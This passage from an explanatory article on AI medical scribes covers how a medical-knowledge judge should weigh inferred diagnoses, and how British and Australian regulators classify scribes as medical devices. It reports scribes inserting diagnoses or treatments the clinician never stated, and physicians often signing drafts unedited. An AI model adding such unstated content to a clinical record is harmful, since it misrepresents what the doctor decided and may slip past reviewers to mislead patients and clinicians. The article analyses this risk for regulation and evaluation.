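A judge with medical knowledge is most useful for questions about medicine, such as whether Zestril is lisinopril or whether burning after meals suggests an ulcer. It should require evidence from the conversation or the doctor's confirmation for claims about what happened in the consultation, including what the doctor examined, prescribed or decided. An inferred diagnosis is partly a question about medicine and partly one about what the doctor decided, so it is safest to label it as suspected and ask the doctor to confirm it. Confirmation is easier here than for "their son" in the kindergarten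 chat, because the doctor is the only person who knows the answer and is about to sign the note.

### When an inference changes the product

Regulators draw a similar line for a different reason. In Britain, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) sets out which scribes count as medical devices. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, products intended to support diagnosis or treatment count as medical devices, but some that only transcribe and summarize for a clinician to review do not. The Royal College of Physicians has objected, arguing that scribes already interpret and prioritize what is said.

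In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also classifies a scribe by its intended use. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* reports that a scribe becomes a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or treatment recommendation that the practitioner did not explicitly state. A scribe that adds the unspoken "peptic ulcer disease" would seem to meet that definition, although inference-aware scoring credits the addition. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes a TGA report in which users describe scribes that frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond the clinician's own.

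The British exemption depends on a clinician reviewing the draft, and a plausible addition is the kind of error a reviewer is most likely to miss. In the California pilot, Taylor and colleagues had editing records for 960 notes, and physicians had changed nothing in 143 of them, about 15%. Some of those drafts were surely correct, but the records cannot show how carefully the physicians had read them.
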